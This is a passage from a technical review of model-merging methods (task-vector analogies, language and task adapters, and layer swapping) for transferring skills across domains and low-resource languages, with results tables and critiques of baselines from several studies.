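Estimate: m + a₂ + b₂ + c₁₂ − c₁₁ + c₂₁

True vector: m + a₂ + b₂ + c₂₂

Error: c₂₂ − c₁₂ − c₂₁ + c₁₁

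So the rule correctly predicts everything that depends on the domain alone or the task alone. It is exact when the four interactions cancel, which can happen even if none of them is zero. Here is an example for a single weight.

| Change in one weight | Summaries | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 2.3 (missing) |

The rule predicts 1.4 − 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.0, but the true value is 2.3. The error is 0.3 because switching from summaries to maths adds 0.7 in Swahili but only 0.4 in English. In a real case, calculating this error would require the missing model.

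With the same numbers, the Swahili summaries vector alone would miss the true value by 0.7 and the English maths vector alone would miss it by 0.9, so the analogy is better than either. But if maths and summaries changed the weights in nearly the same way, the Swahili summaries vector would already be close to the target, and the other two vectors would mostly add errors of their own. A fair test therefore compares the analogy with each positive vector alone, and preferably also with their sum without the subtraction.

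In practice, chance also contributes a lot to the interactions. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned image models on satellite pictures and on textures three times each, changing only the random seed. The weight changes from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.14 to 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Most of each weight change was specific to its run, and an analogy combines these run-specific parts from three runs.

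This matters less than it seems to, because the runs had very similar effects on behaviour. When Park and Cho also measured how fine-tuning changed the match between images and labels, the similarity between seeds was 0.93 to 0.97. An estimate can therefore be far from the true vector and still produce a good model. The error formula gives conditions that guarantee an analogy will work, but test scores are needed to determine whether a particular analogy did.

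### Reviews, sketches and kings

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the rule in the same paper as task vectors and tested it in three experiments. In the review experiment, they predicted a sentiment model for Yelp from one for Amazon, and vice versa. The second task was predicting each site's ordinary text, which needs no labels. They estimated the Yelp sentiment model as Amazon sentiment minus Amazon text plus Yelp text.

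The model built by analogy was more accurate than the sentiment model from the other site in all six tests (two sites, three sizes of T5). The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points and averaged 0.9, a little over half the gain from training on the target site's labels. The largest gain was on Amazon with the middle-sized T5, where accuracy rose from 90.8% to 92.7%, compared with 93.2% for a model trained on Amazon labels.

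These gains are over one of the positive vectors, so they are better evidence than gains over the base model. However, the researchers used one scale for the sentiment vector and another for the two text vectors, and tried 11 values of each. One of the 121 settings is the other site's sentiment model with no text vectors added, so the search could hardly do worse than that model. Picking the best of so many settings could explain a gain of 0.1 points, though probably not 1.9.

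The second experiment used photographs and human sketches of 125 kinds of object. Ilharco and colleagues split these into two halves, which they illustrate with dogs and lions. To classify sketches of lions, they added the vectors for sketches of dogs and photographs of lions, then subtracted the vector for photographs of dogs. They left out each of the four combinations in turn, using three sizes of CLIP.

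The analogy raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over the base model, and almost all of the gain came from sketches. Averaged by style, accuracy rose from about 75% to 81% on sketches and from 91.5% to 92.0% on photographs. The researchers estimate that the analogy helped about as much as a hundred labelled images would. Its benefit shrank as real labels became available. With four labelled images per class, starting from the analogy rather than the base model raised accuracy by only about 0.7 points.

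The experiment compares the merged model only with the base model. When the target is sketches of lions, one of the three models being merged was trained on sketches of dogs. That model may have learned to handle sketches in general, and it could account for most of the six-point gain on its own.

Some evidence suggests that the subtraction helped. When the researchers tuned a separate scale for each vector, the best scales averaged 0.32 for the two added vectors and 0.28 for the subtracted one. If the subtraction had been useless, its best scale should have been closer to zero. The paper doesn't report a score without the subtraction, so it is unclear how much it helped. Tuning the three scales separately gained another 0.7 points over using one scale, but required a thousand evaluations instead of ten.

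The last experiment used 200 pictures from an image search, 50 each of kings, queens, men and women. The estimate for kings was queens plus men minus women. CLIP can already recognize kings, so to imitate a new concept the researchers trained each model to label its pictures "something", a label added to the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet labels. The base models scored 0% on this label. The estimated model scored between 30% and 69% with the smallest CLIP and between 96% and 100% with the largest, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

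This result may be less impressive than it looks, because all three source models had learned to answer "something" to a picture of a person. A model trained only on queens might well give the same answer for a king. The ImageNet test would hardly reveal this, since very few of its classes are people.

### From synthetic to real handwriting

Printing text in a font that looks like handwriting is easy, but transcribing real manuscripts takes a lot of work. In *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies*, Garrido-Munoz, Panariello and colleagues (2026) built a grid with languages as the domains and synthetic and real handwriting as the two tasks. To read real Spanish handwriting, they took a model trained on synthetic Spanish and added the difference between a model trained on real Italian handwriting and one trained on synthetic Italian.

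No suitable base model existed, so they trained one on plain synthetic text in five languages, using about 3,700 fonts. For each language they then trained a model on more realistic synthetic images, with backgrounds and distortions, and fine-tuned it further on real handwriting. They repeated this for six architectures, from 2.7 million to 523 million weights.

They also avoided the common problem of tuning on target data by choosing the scale on real handwriting from other languages. Character error was on average between 0.4 and 1.5 points higher than with tuning on the target language, which is a modest increase given that the method needs no target data.

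When the step came from the single source language that did best on the other languages, the share of wrong characters fell by 0.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the architecture, but the share of wrong words rose for five of the six architectures. Character errors fell by 2.6 to 5.3 points with a source chosen because its letter sequences resemble the target's, and by 3.7 to 8.1 points with several sources weighted by this resemblance.

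The choice of weights made little difference. Weighting sources by the best of the three similarity measures cut errors by an average of 5.6 points across the six architectures, and weighting them equally cut errors by a little over five. Dividing the sum of the steps by the number of sources mattered much more. Without that division, equal weighting raised errors by 15 points for the smallest TrOCR model, although it lowered them for three of the other five architectures.

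Results vary widely between languages, which the averages don't show. The table shows character error rates for the middle-sized TrOCR model, with sources weighted by the letter sequences they share with the target.

| Test handwriting | Synthetic only | Analogy | Trained on real target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 1999, 657 writers | 14.8 | 15.1 | 6.3 |
| French, 2011, about 1,300 writers | 22.2 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
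| Italian, 17th–18th century, one writer | 40.3 | 26.3 | 3.5 |
| Spanish, 1545, one writer | 31.6 | 21.8 | 2.2 |
| German, 15th–19th century | 79.6 | 79.3 | 6.4 |

Most of the gain is on Italian and Spanish, and the German output is still unreadable. Even on Italian, the model built by analogy makes more than seven times as many errors as one trained on real Italian pages. Averaged over languages, this version of the method closes between 12% and 21% of the gap, depending on the architecture.

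Garrido-Munoz and colleagues found that the step carries over better between similar languages, such as Italian and Spanish. But each language has only one dataset, and the Italian and Spanish datasets each consist of old manuscripts by one writer, so similar handwriting may have helped rather than similar language. The step also improved reading in languages that weren't used to build the merged model, so some of it is probably a general adjustment to real ink and paper.

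The baseline, the synthetic model for the target language, is one of the positive vectors, so the gains show that adding the step from another language helps. The main results leave out the other positive vector, which in the example would be the real Italian model applied directly to Spanish. That model could be a strong baseline because all five languages use the Latin alphabet.

### Adding explanations to image classifiers

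*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) used the rule to make image classifiers explain their answers. Its version of CLIP divides an image into 49 squares and scores each one by how much it supports the label. Training this ability requires reference scores, which came from Kernel SHAP. This method hides different parts of an image hundreds of times and uses the changes in the prediction to estimate how much each part contributed.

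The researchers trained two models on ImageNet, one only to classify and one to classify and explain. They subtracted the first model's weights from the second's, multiplied the difference by 0.7, and added it to classifiers for ten other datasets, including cars, textures and traffic signs. The analogy is exact if learning to explain changes the weights by the same amount on ImageNet as on the target dataset, which is the same as requiring the interactions above to cancel.

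Unlike the other studies, this one reports results for each of the two positive vectors alone. The rank correlation in the table measures how well the order of the squares agrees with the reference scores. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Average over ten datasets | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.5 | −0.095 |
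| Target classifier | 89.0 | −0.145 |
| ImageNet model with explanations | 35.3 | 0.197 |
| Analogy | 88.6 | 0.200 |
| Trained on target explanations | 90.9 | 0.242 |

The analogy is no better than the ImageNet model at explaining and slightly worse than the target classifier at classifying, but it can do both, whereas each of those models fails badly at one. The pattern was the same with a larger CLIP, with accuracy of 92.8% for the analogy, 94.0% for the target classifier and 50.1% for the ImageNet model.

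If one model chose the labels and the other produced the explanations, the explanations would not describe the model that chose the labels. Yoshikawa and colleagues checked whether the merged model's explanations described its own decisions by hiding the squares it had marked as important or unimportant and measuring how its predictions changed. Its explanations did at least as well as Kernel SHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons, and they needed one run of the network instead of about 500.

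The subtraction seems to have been useful. In controls on a slightly different group of ten datasets, the researchers replaced the difference between the ImageNet models with other vectors. One control, which they label full fine-tuning, appears to add the whole ImageNet vector without subtracting anything. The resulting model's explanations were about as good as the analogy's, with a rank correlation of 0.215 against 0.204, but its accuracy was 87.2% instead of 91.1%. Shrinking this vector to the length of the analogy's step restored the accuracy but cut the rank correlation to 0.046.

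Another control shows that some of the transferred ability is crude. The researchers retrained the explaining model with each image paired with another image's reference scores. The resulting vector still gave 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the single most important square. Much of what transferred may be a general habit, such as favouring the middle of the image, with a smaller part that depends on the image's content.

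A further test covered all 56 source-target pairs from eight datasets. The explanation error fell in every case, and 55 of the merged models kept at least 90% of the target classifier's accuracy. The other model, which added a step learned on handwritten digits to a classifier of car models, kept 79%.

### Does the analogy beat a single model?

The table shows which of the relevant comparisons each experiment reports.

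| Experiment | Right task, wrong domain | Right domain, wrong task | Sum without subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | yes | no | no |
| Photographs and sketches | no | no | no |
| Kings and queens | no | no | no |
| Handwriting | not in the main results | yes | no |
| Explanations | yes | yes | apparently |

Park and Cho made all three comparisons in an appendix. Their paper is mainly about moving task vectors between models with different architectures. To learn whether analogies still work after the move, they first had to test them in the ordinary setting, where all the vectors come from one base model.

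They built two grids from DomainNet, a collection of object pictures in six styles. The first followed the design of Ilharco and colleagues, in which each of two arbitrary halves of the class list appears as photographs and as sketches. The second was meant to give the analogy a better chance. Its tasks were recognising 115 living or natural things and 115 manufactured ones, and its styles were photographs and paintings, which are more alike than photographs and sketches. They left out each of the four combinations in turn for six families of CLIP-like models, which gives 24 cells per grid.

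| Average accuracy on the missing combination (%) | Photographs and sketches | Photographs and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.99 | 87.88 |
| Right classes, wrong style | 90.63 | 88.47 |
| Right style, wrong classes | 90.80 | 88.70 |
| Full analogy | 90.90 | 88.61 |
| Sum without subtraction | 91.05 | 88.88 |
| Missing combination's own vector | 92.17 | 90.76 |

The analogy improved on the base model by 0.91 points on the first grid and 0.73 on the second. The better positive vector in each cell did slightly better alone, gaining 0.95 and 0.91 points. Leaving out the subtraction gave the best result, but it beat the better single vector by only 0.11 and 0.09 points. These margins are well within the noise, since they varied by 0.33 and 0.42 points across cells and each cell's accuracy had a standard error of 0.87.

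Picking the better vector in each cell after seeing the scores is slightly unfair to the analogy, because a user without labels couldn't do that. But it makes almost no difference, because always using the vector with the right style, which needs no labels, comes within 0.1 points of the full analogy on both grids.

Park and Cho repeated the test with their own method, which edits a model's last layer to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning instead of adding up weight changes. The gains over the base model were smaller, at 0.53 and 0.39 points, and a single vector again gave nearly all of them. Across both grids and both methods, dropping the subtraction worked better in 14 to 18 of the 24 cells.

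However, the experiment left little room for improvement. The missing combination's own vector gained only 2.18 and 2.88 points over the base model, so any differences between methods would have been fractions of a point. These gains may understate what was possible, because the researchers seem to have applied this vector at the same reduced strength as the others. The sketch experiment of Ilharco and colleagues left much more room for improvement, since the base models scored only about 75% on sketches.

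The two tasks in each grid were also very similar. Both consist of matching pictures to class names, and CLIP gets the names from its text encoder, which the fine-tuning did not change. If the tasks have nearly the same effect on the weights, then b₁ and b₂ are nearly equal, and τ₁₂ − τ₁₁ contains little except interactions and noise. The rule then reduces to τ₂₁, the vector with the right style, which would explain why this vector did about as well alone. The same reasoning weakens the original sketch result, since its two tasks were also arbitrary halves of a class list.

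The last limitation is that Park and Cho fixed the strength at 0.5 in advance, whereas Ilharco and colleagues tuned theirs. When Park and Cho doubled it to 1, the analogy fell below the base model on both grids, while a single vector still gained a little. They conclude that the operation isn't worth running at any strength, but two settings are not enough to show that. The best strengths in the sketch experiment were around 0.3, although those were for full fine-tunes and may not suit the small adapters that Park and Cho used.

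Their result is therefore strong evidence against analogies between similar classification tasks, but much weaker evidence against them in cases like the explanations, where the two tasks differ greatly. The subtraction should help most when a positive vector contains something that would harm the target. The ImageNet vector contained a lot of ImageNet classification, and leaving it in apparently lowered accuracy by about four points. Subtracting the English text adapter may have improved Chronopoulou and colleagues' summaries for the same reason.

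## Swapping or adding language adapters and task adapters

With one adapter for each language and one for each task, covering ten tasks in fifty languages takes 60 adapters instead of 500 separate models. This design can also work for languages that have plain text but no labelled data.

Researchers first combined language and task training by stacking adapters inside a network, and later by adding up the weight changes from fine-tuning. The early gains were large and the later ones much smaller, probably because newer base models already perform well in more of the test languages.

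### Replacing the English adapter

Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, introduced the stacking approach. Unlike LoRA, which changes existing weights, their adapters are small extra layers. Each adapter compresses a layer's output h into fewer numbers, sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU step), expands the result to the original size, and adds it to r, a copy of the signal that bypasses the adapter:

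Adapter(h) = U · ReLU(D · h) + r

Training changes only the matrices D and U. The main base model was XLM-R Base, which was pretrained on text in 100 languages and represents each token with 768 numbers. Language adapters compress these to 384 numbers, and task adapters compress them to 48.

To find names in Quechua text when only English text has labelled names, the method works as follows:

1. Train an English adapter and a Quechua adapter on Wikipedia text in each language. The model has to fill in hidden words, which needs no labels.
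2. Insert the English adapter into every layer, freeze it, and put a new task adapter after it. Train the task adapter on the labelled English sentences.
3. Replace the English adapter with the Quechua one, keep the task adapter, and run the model on Quechua.

The second step is meant to keep English out of the task adapter, which has less need to learn the language when an English adapter is already in place. The task adapter is also trained on input that has passed through a language adapter, as its input will in Quechua. But the Quechua adapter's output may not be similar enough to the English adapter's for the swap to work.

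MAD-X also puts a small adapter next to the word embeddings to help with vocabulary that the base model covers poorly. Together, the adapters add about 3% to the model's size. Strictly speaking, MAD-X stacks adapters rather than merging them. Because of the ReLU step, they can't be folded into the existing weights as LoRA can, so they slow the model down slightly.

Pfeiffer and colleagues tested name recognition in 16 languages, half of them missing from XLM-R's pretraining. With English as the source, ordinary fine-tuning averaged an F1 score of 41.6 on the other 15 languages. F1 is lowered by both missed names and false ones. A task adapter without a language adapter scored 41.9, and MAD-X scored 53.2.

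Another baseline, which fine-tuned all of XLM-R on plain text in the target language and then on the English labels, came very close to MAD-X with a score of 52.8. Most of the improvement when transferring from English therefore came from using target-language text at all. MAD-X had a clearer lead on the average over all 16 source languages, at 38.2 against 35.2. It also takes much less storage, because the other approach needs a new copy of the whole model for every combination of task and language.

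MAD-X's gains were small on the other two tasks. On XCOPA, where a model picks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, MAD-X scored 61.5% and the best ordinary XLM-R model scored 60.7%. Guessing would score 50%. On question answering in languages with large Wikipedias, the two were about equal.

### Adding changes to a few weights

Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, replaced the extra layers with task vectors that are zero almost everywhere. They fine-tune the whole model once, record which weights moved furthest, and reset everything. Then they fine-tune again with only those weights free to change. Adding one such change for the task and one for the language gives the final model:

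θ = θ₀ + φ(task) + φ(language)

The task change comes from training on English labels with the English language change already in place. If θ′ is the result of that training, then φ(task) = θ′ − θ₀ − φ(English). Substituting this into the sum for a Quechua model gives:

θ = θ′ − φ(English) + φ(Quechua)

This is the same swap as in MAD-X, done by arithmetic. It also forms an analogy in which the second task is predicting text. The final model has the same size and speed as the base model.

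Sparsity should reduce interference because two changes can only conflict at weights they both alter. If a language change alters 4% of the weights and a task change alters an independently chosen 8%, they overlap at about 0.3% of all weights. If each altered half the weights, the overlap would be 25%. Real changes aren't independent, since training on different text may alter some of the same weights, but the overlap should still shrink as the changes get sparser.

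Ansell and colleagues tested this by varying how many weights could change, from 5% to 100%. Scores on name recognition and grammatical parsing fell markedly above about 30%. They point out that overfitting could also explain the drop, because more free weights make it easier to memorise the training data. Making two equally large changes to separate sets of weights would help distinguish the explanations.

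The main comparison covers 35 languages, most of them missing from the base models' pretraining. The base model was multilingual BERT for the first three tasks in the table and XLM-R for the last. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Average on target languages | English task change only | MAD-X | Random sparse weights | Selected sparse weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
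| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) | 51.3 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| Parsing (correct labelled links) | 19.9 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 37.8 |
| Name recognition (F1) | 55.3 | 69.9 | – | 71.7 |
| Inference (accuracy) | 39.9 | 49.5 | – | 51.4 |

The sparse method beat MAD-X by 1.8 to 3.7 points. Adding a language module raised scores by 11.5 to 19.8 points, so having one mattered much more than the choice between the two methods. Changing an equally sparse set of randomly chosen weights did about as well as MAD-X, so the sparse method's lead can't come from sparsity alone and also depends on which weights change.

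The inference test includes a translation baseline, which most work on merging leaves out. A model trained on English examples machine-translated into each target language scored 48.7%, compared with 51.4% for the sparse method. The test covered ten indigenous languages of the Americas with little parallel text for training a translator, so translation would probably be harder to beat for languages with more of it.

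More varied task data helped even more than the better method. When Ansell and colleagues trained the parsing change on eleven languages instead of only English, the score rose from 37.8 to 47.6. Teams with labels in several languages should therefore use them before putting much effort into how they combine modules.

### Adding and subtracting LoRA adapters

Chronopoulou and colleagues applied the same idea to summarisation with PaLM 2, a much larger Google model. *AdaMergeX* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar formula for five kinds of task. It appeared in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, but the numbers below come from its first preprint.

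Both methods need English labels for the task and plain text in English and the target language. For a Swahili model, the formulas are:

Chronopoulou and colleagues: λ · τ(task, English) + (1 − λ) · [τ(text, Swahili) − τ(text, English)]

AdaMergeX: τ(task, English) + t · [τ(text, Swahili) − τ(text, English)]

Here τ stands for an adapter's weights, and λ and t set the strength of the language step. The table shows the calculation for one adapter weight, with maths as the task.

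| | Value of one adapter weight |
|---|---|
| English maths adapter | 0.50 |
| Swahili text adapter | 0.30 |
| English text adapter | 0.10 |
| Language step | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| AdaMergeX, t = 0.25 | 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.55 |
| Chronopoulou and colleagues, λ = 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.44 |

The last result is exactly 80% of the one above it. In general, the formula with λ gives λ times the AdaMergeX result with t = (1 − λ)/λ. Giving the language step a larger share therefore weakens the task adapter, whereas AdaMergeX keeps it at full strength.

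Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to LoRA's two thin matrices separately. As with averaging, this doesn't give the same result as combining the weight changes themselves.

Another kind of adapter, (IA)³, multiplies signals in the network by learned factors instead of adding to the weights, so AdaMergeX merges these adapters using ratios. If the factors are 1.2 for English maths, 1.1 for Swahili text and 1.0 for English text, the new factor at t = 1 is 1.2 × 1.1/1.0 = 1.32. Using the additive rule on (IA)³, or the ratio rule on LoRA, made the results much worse.

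### Gains of about a point

In Chronopoulou and colleagues' experiments, the average ROUGE-2 score rose from 24.2 to 25.0, but the gain varied widely between languages. Ukrainian rose from 17.4 to 20.9, which was about 40% of the total improvement. The other ten languages gained half a point on average. When the task adapter came from any of ten other languages instead of English, Ukrainian gained between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

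This suggests that the language step corrected a problem specific to the English adapter, perhaps a tendency to write Ukrainian summaries in English. Results on question answering fit this explanation. In that task the model only has to copy a phrase from a passage, so it rarely has to choose a language, and the language step barely changed the score. The English adapter alone scored 83.0, adding the target text adapter gave 83.3, and also subtracting the English text adapter gave 83.2.

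Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a mostly English model, in twelve languages. They set t using French validation examples, or Vietnamese ones when a task had no French data, and kept that value for the other languages. Choosing t this way requires labels in only one language per task.

| Average over target languages | Base model | English fine-tuning | AdaMergeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MGSM) | 2.7 | 17.4 | 19.2 |
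| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 52.3 | 58.1 | 59.0 |
| Inference (XNLI) | 14.8 | 30.3 | 33.6 |
| Question answering (XQuAD) | 0.0 | 31.0 | 31.6 |
| Summaries (XL-Sum) | 20.9 | 22.9 | 23.3 |
| Average | 18.1 | 31.9 | 33.3 |

The largest gain is on inference, but that task has three possible answers, so random guessing would score 33.3%. The other four tasks gain an average of 0.9 points. But the gains are fairly consistent, averaging 1.5 to 2.4 points whether the task adapter came from German, French, Spanish, Thai or Vietnamese. Merging adapters by plain addition scored only 25.4, well below English fine-tuning, so the merging method matters on this model.

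The preprint also reports large gains over the older methods, but its comparison with MAD-X has errors. On XCOPA, it reports averages of 59.5 for MAD-X and 67.5 for AdaMergeX, but the four MAD-X scores it lists average 61.1. On question answering, its four MAD-X scores are identical to those Ansell and colleagues published for ordinary fine-tuning of XLM-R Base. They also appear under the wrong languages, including Swahili, which the test doesn't cover. The reported lead of 15.9 points therefore can't be used to compare AdaMergeX with MAD-X.

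The scores for sparse fine-tuning also match those that Ansell and colleagues published for a version trained on questions in several languages. AdaMergeX still scored 4.6 points higher, which is more impressive if it was trained only on English questions. But the two papers may have scored answers differently, and a fair test would rerun all the methods on the same data.

### When the base model already knows the language

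Whether a target language was in the base model's pretraining data explains much of the difference between the early and later results. The averages below come from the per-language scores reported by Pfeiffer and colleagues and by Ansell and colleagues.

| Task and method | Target languages | Task module only | With language module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, sparse changes | 13 missing from pretraining | 48.5 | 72.9 |
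| Tagging, sparse changes | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| Names, sparse changes | 7 missing from pretraining | 51.3 | 70.2 |
| Names, sparse changes | Swahili, Yoruba | 69.4 | 77.1 |
| Names, MAD-X | 8 missing from pretraining | 39.4 | 57.7 |
| Names, MAD-X | 7 in pretraining | 44.9 | 48.2 |

Language modules added 18 to 24 points in languages missing from pretraining. They added about eight points in Swahili and Yoruba, which made up only a little of multilingual BERT's pretraining data. In Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, they made no difference to tagging.

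Pretraining on a closely related language can also be enough. Multilingual BERT wasn't pretrained on Nigerian Pidgin, but Pidgin's vocabulary is largely English, and the language change raised the model's name recognition score only from 74.4 to 74.6. A related language in the pretraining data doesn't always help, though. Multilingual BERT was pretrained on a lot of Arabic, which is related to Maltese, yet the language change still raised its tagging accuracy on Maltese from 32.6% to 80.6%. Maltese uses the Latin alphabet, which may have kept the model from applying what it had learned from Arabic.

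Llama models seem to follow the same pattern. In *Only for the Unseen Languages, Say the Llamas*, Schlenker, Kunz and colleagues (2025) tested language adapters for 13 languages with Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on question answering and topic classification. The adapters were useful only for languages the models had not seen.

If the base model already knows a language, the remaining problem may be getting it to answer in that language. Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the same factual questions in seven languages, one language at a time. For a typical pair of languages, of the questions the models answered correctly in at least one, they answered about 60% correctly in both. However, models fine-tuned in one language often gave correct answers in English to questions in another. In that situation, a language module only needs to make the model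 answer in a language it already knows.

### When labels or better English training are available

Labelled examples in the target language can make a language adapter unnecessary. In *How to Tune a Multilingual Encoder Model for Germanic Languages*, Oji and Kunz (2025) trained task adapters on labelled data in German, Swedish and Icelandic, with and without a MAD-X-style language adapter underneath. They used mDeBERTa, a newer multilingual model pretrained on all three languages. Across nine combinations of task and language, adding the language adapter changed the score by between −1.0 and +0.8 points, with an average change of −0.06.

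Oji and Kunz suggest that the language adapters had little left to learn because mDeBERTa had probably already seen the text they were trained on. Their experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of having labels, since both conditions held in every test. It also doesn't test an unseen pair of task and language, so it is no evidence against MAD-X in the setting MAD-X was designed for.

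Labels in related languages can have a similar effect. Chronopoulou and colleagues averaged summary adapters from languages related to the target, and the result scored 26.0, compared with 25.6 for an adapter trained on pooled data from all eleven training languages. Adding the language step to this average did not change the score.

A, Sen and colleagues found in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) that better training on English alone can also rival the gains from a language module. Their main method, prefix tuning, gives the model ten learned vectors to attend to in most layers and leaves its weights unchanged. On Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 78.7% on natural language inference in 15 languages, compared with 74.4% for LoRA, and scored 78.1 on question answering, compared with 74.1 for LoRA. These gains of about four points required no target-language text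 and are larger than most gains from adapting large models to a language.

But the improvement was smallest in the languages that most needed it. In Swahili inference, prefix tuning scored 60.3% and LoRA 60.2%. In a reading test with four answer choices per question, prefix tuning reached 82.2% in Persian but only 33.0% in Shan and 29.8% in Tigrinya, where guessing would score about 25%.

The problem is clearer in maths. After English training with Llama Adapter, a variant of prefix tuning, accuracy on English problems rose from 50.4% to 53.6%, but it fell from 13.2% to 8.0% in Swahili, from 16.4% to 9.6% in Bengali, and from 12.4% to 2.0% in Telugu. LoRA did worse in all four languages. Learning a task in English can therefore make a model worse at the same task in a language it knows poorly, which leaves plenty of room for improvement from a language module or another approach, such as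 replacing layers.

*MLM*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reverses the training order used in MAD-X to fit the language adapter to the task. The method trains the task adapter first, freezes it, and trains the language adapter with the task adapter in place. It then interpolates between the two and briefly trains the result so that they work together. The paper reports consistent gains on exam questions in Spanish and Hindi with two small Llama models. A language adapter trained this way may suit one task better, but the method loses MAD-X's advantage of reusing the same language adapter for every task. The final training stage also makes it harder to tell whether the gain comes from the merge.

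### Borrowing from a related language in speech recognition

A language adapter can also help a related language that has some labelled data. *Sequential Adapter Stacking for Cross-Lingual Low-Resource ASR* (Dang, Qian and Knill, 2026) trained an adapter for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on about 120 hours of speech in one language, froze it, and stacked a second adapter on top. The second adapter learned the target language from 7 to 13 hours of transcribed speech, so the combination of task and language was not unseen. Both adapters stay in place, whereas MAD-X swaps one language adapter for another.

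| Word error rate (%) | Asturian | Assamese | Xhosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target adapter alone | 16.8 | 40.5 | 49.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 15.7 | 36.3 | 41.9 |
| Stacked on the closest language | 14.9 | 34.1 | 38.5 |
| Stacked on Mandarin | 16.3 | 40.4 | 44.3 |

The closest languages were Spanish for Asturian, Bengali for Assamese and Zulu for Xhosa. Whisper's pretraining included about 11,100 hours of Spanish, 1.3 hours of Bengali and no Zulu. Compared with the target adapter alone, stacking cut errors by 11% in Asturian, 16% in Assamese and 22% in Xhosa. This order is consistent with adapters helping most where the base model had the least training data, but three languages are too few to establish a trend.

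Some of the Xhosa gain came from having more weights. Doubling the size of the single adapter cut the error rate from 49.6% to 45.6%, and stacking it on an adapter for Mandarin, an unrelated language, cut it to 44.3%. The Zulu adapter clearly helped beyond this. Stacking may not be essential, since initializing the target adapter with the related language's weights worked equally well for Xhosa and slightly better for Assamese.

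The related language mattered more when target data was scarce. With one hour of Xhosa, stacking had an error rate of 47.5%, compared with 63.9% for full fine-tuning. With one hour of Asturian, stacking was slightly worse than full fine-tuning (21.8% compared with 21.3%), probably because Whisper was already so good at Spanish.

### When to train a language module

A separate language module is most likely to be worth training when the base model was trained on little text in the language or its close relatives, and there is no labeled data for the task in that language. If the model already handles the language well, a language module will probably improve on English fine-tuning by about one point. Text generation is a partial exception, because a language module can help stop the model from answering in English.

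The largest gains were in tagging words, finding names and parsing sentences, all with small models from before 2021. These tasks depend heavily on recognising words and grammar, which a model can learn from plain text. There is much less evidence that a language module can carry over harder skills. In AdaMergeX's maths test, the merged model scored 1.8 points higher than English fine-tuning but still got about four in five problems wrong.

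## Replacing layers to carry mathematics into low-resource languages

Layer swapping takes most layers whole from one model or the other, whereas task arithmetic adds up weight changes throughout a network. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2025) built a model for maths in Swahili from two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned on English maths problems and the other on general instructions in Swahili. They replaced the first and last few layers of the maths model with those of the Swahili model.

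This is a separate-factor design, except that the Swahili model learns from instructions with answers instead of plain text. Its training data covers tasks such as translation and question answering but contains no maths. Each model trained on 30,000 to 40,000 examples.

### Why the outer layers

Llama 3.1 8B passes text through 32 layers. Earlier studies of models trained mostly on English suggested that the first few layers convert other languages into an internal form close to English, and that the last few convert the result back. If the reasoning happens in between, a model needs its Swahili training mainly in the first and last layers and its maths training mainly in the middle ones.

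Bandarkar and colleagues looked for this pattern in the weight changes. The language-trained models changed most in the first and last couple of layers, mostly in the attention weights, which control how each word draws on the words before it. The maths models barely changed in the first 16 layers and changed most in the second half.

A large change isn't necessarily an important one, so their next test is more informative. They reset the first five and last two layers of the maths models to their original values, and the models kept their improvement in maths, so those layers could come from another model. Keeping only the largest changes, wherever they were, was much less useful, because the maths models needed more than 70% to 80% of their weights updated to perform as well. That many updates could easily have interfered with the other model's.

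The merged model combines the two constituents as follows.

| Part of the merged model | Source |
|---|---|
| First 3 to 5 layers | Swahili model |
| Next 0 to 2 layers | average of the two |
| Middle layers | maths model |
| Next 0 to 2 layers | average of the two |
| Last 0 to 2 layers | Swahili model |
| Word embeddings and output layer | average of the two |

Settings within these ranges gave similar results, though Telugu, where Llama was weakest, did best with more layers from the language-tuned model, and Japanese did best with close to the minimum number.

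The averaged layers form a transition zone, so that a layer doesn't receive its input directly from one that was trained separately. Including them made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the two models had trained too briefly to diverge, and expect transition layers to matter after longer training.

Layer swapping works the same way with LoRA. The merged model takes the adapters for its outer layers from one fine-tuned model and those for its middle layers from the other. It copies each of these adapters whole, so the problem of averaging an adapter's two matrices separately can arise only in the transition zone.

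### Gains in Swahili and Telugu but not Japanese

Bandarkar and colleagues kept the three best checkpoints of each kind of model, which gave nine possible pairs per language. The table shows average accuracy on MGSM, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

| | Base model | Target language only | English maths only | Averaging, best settings | Layer swapping, default | Layer swapping, best settings |
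|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
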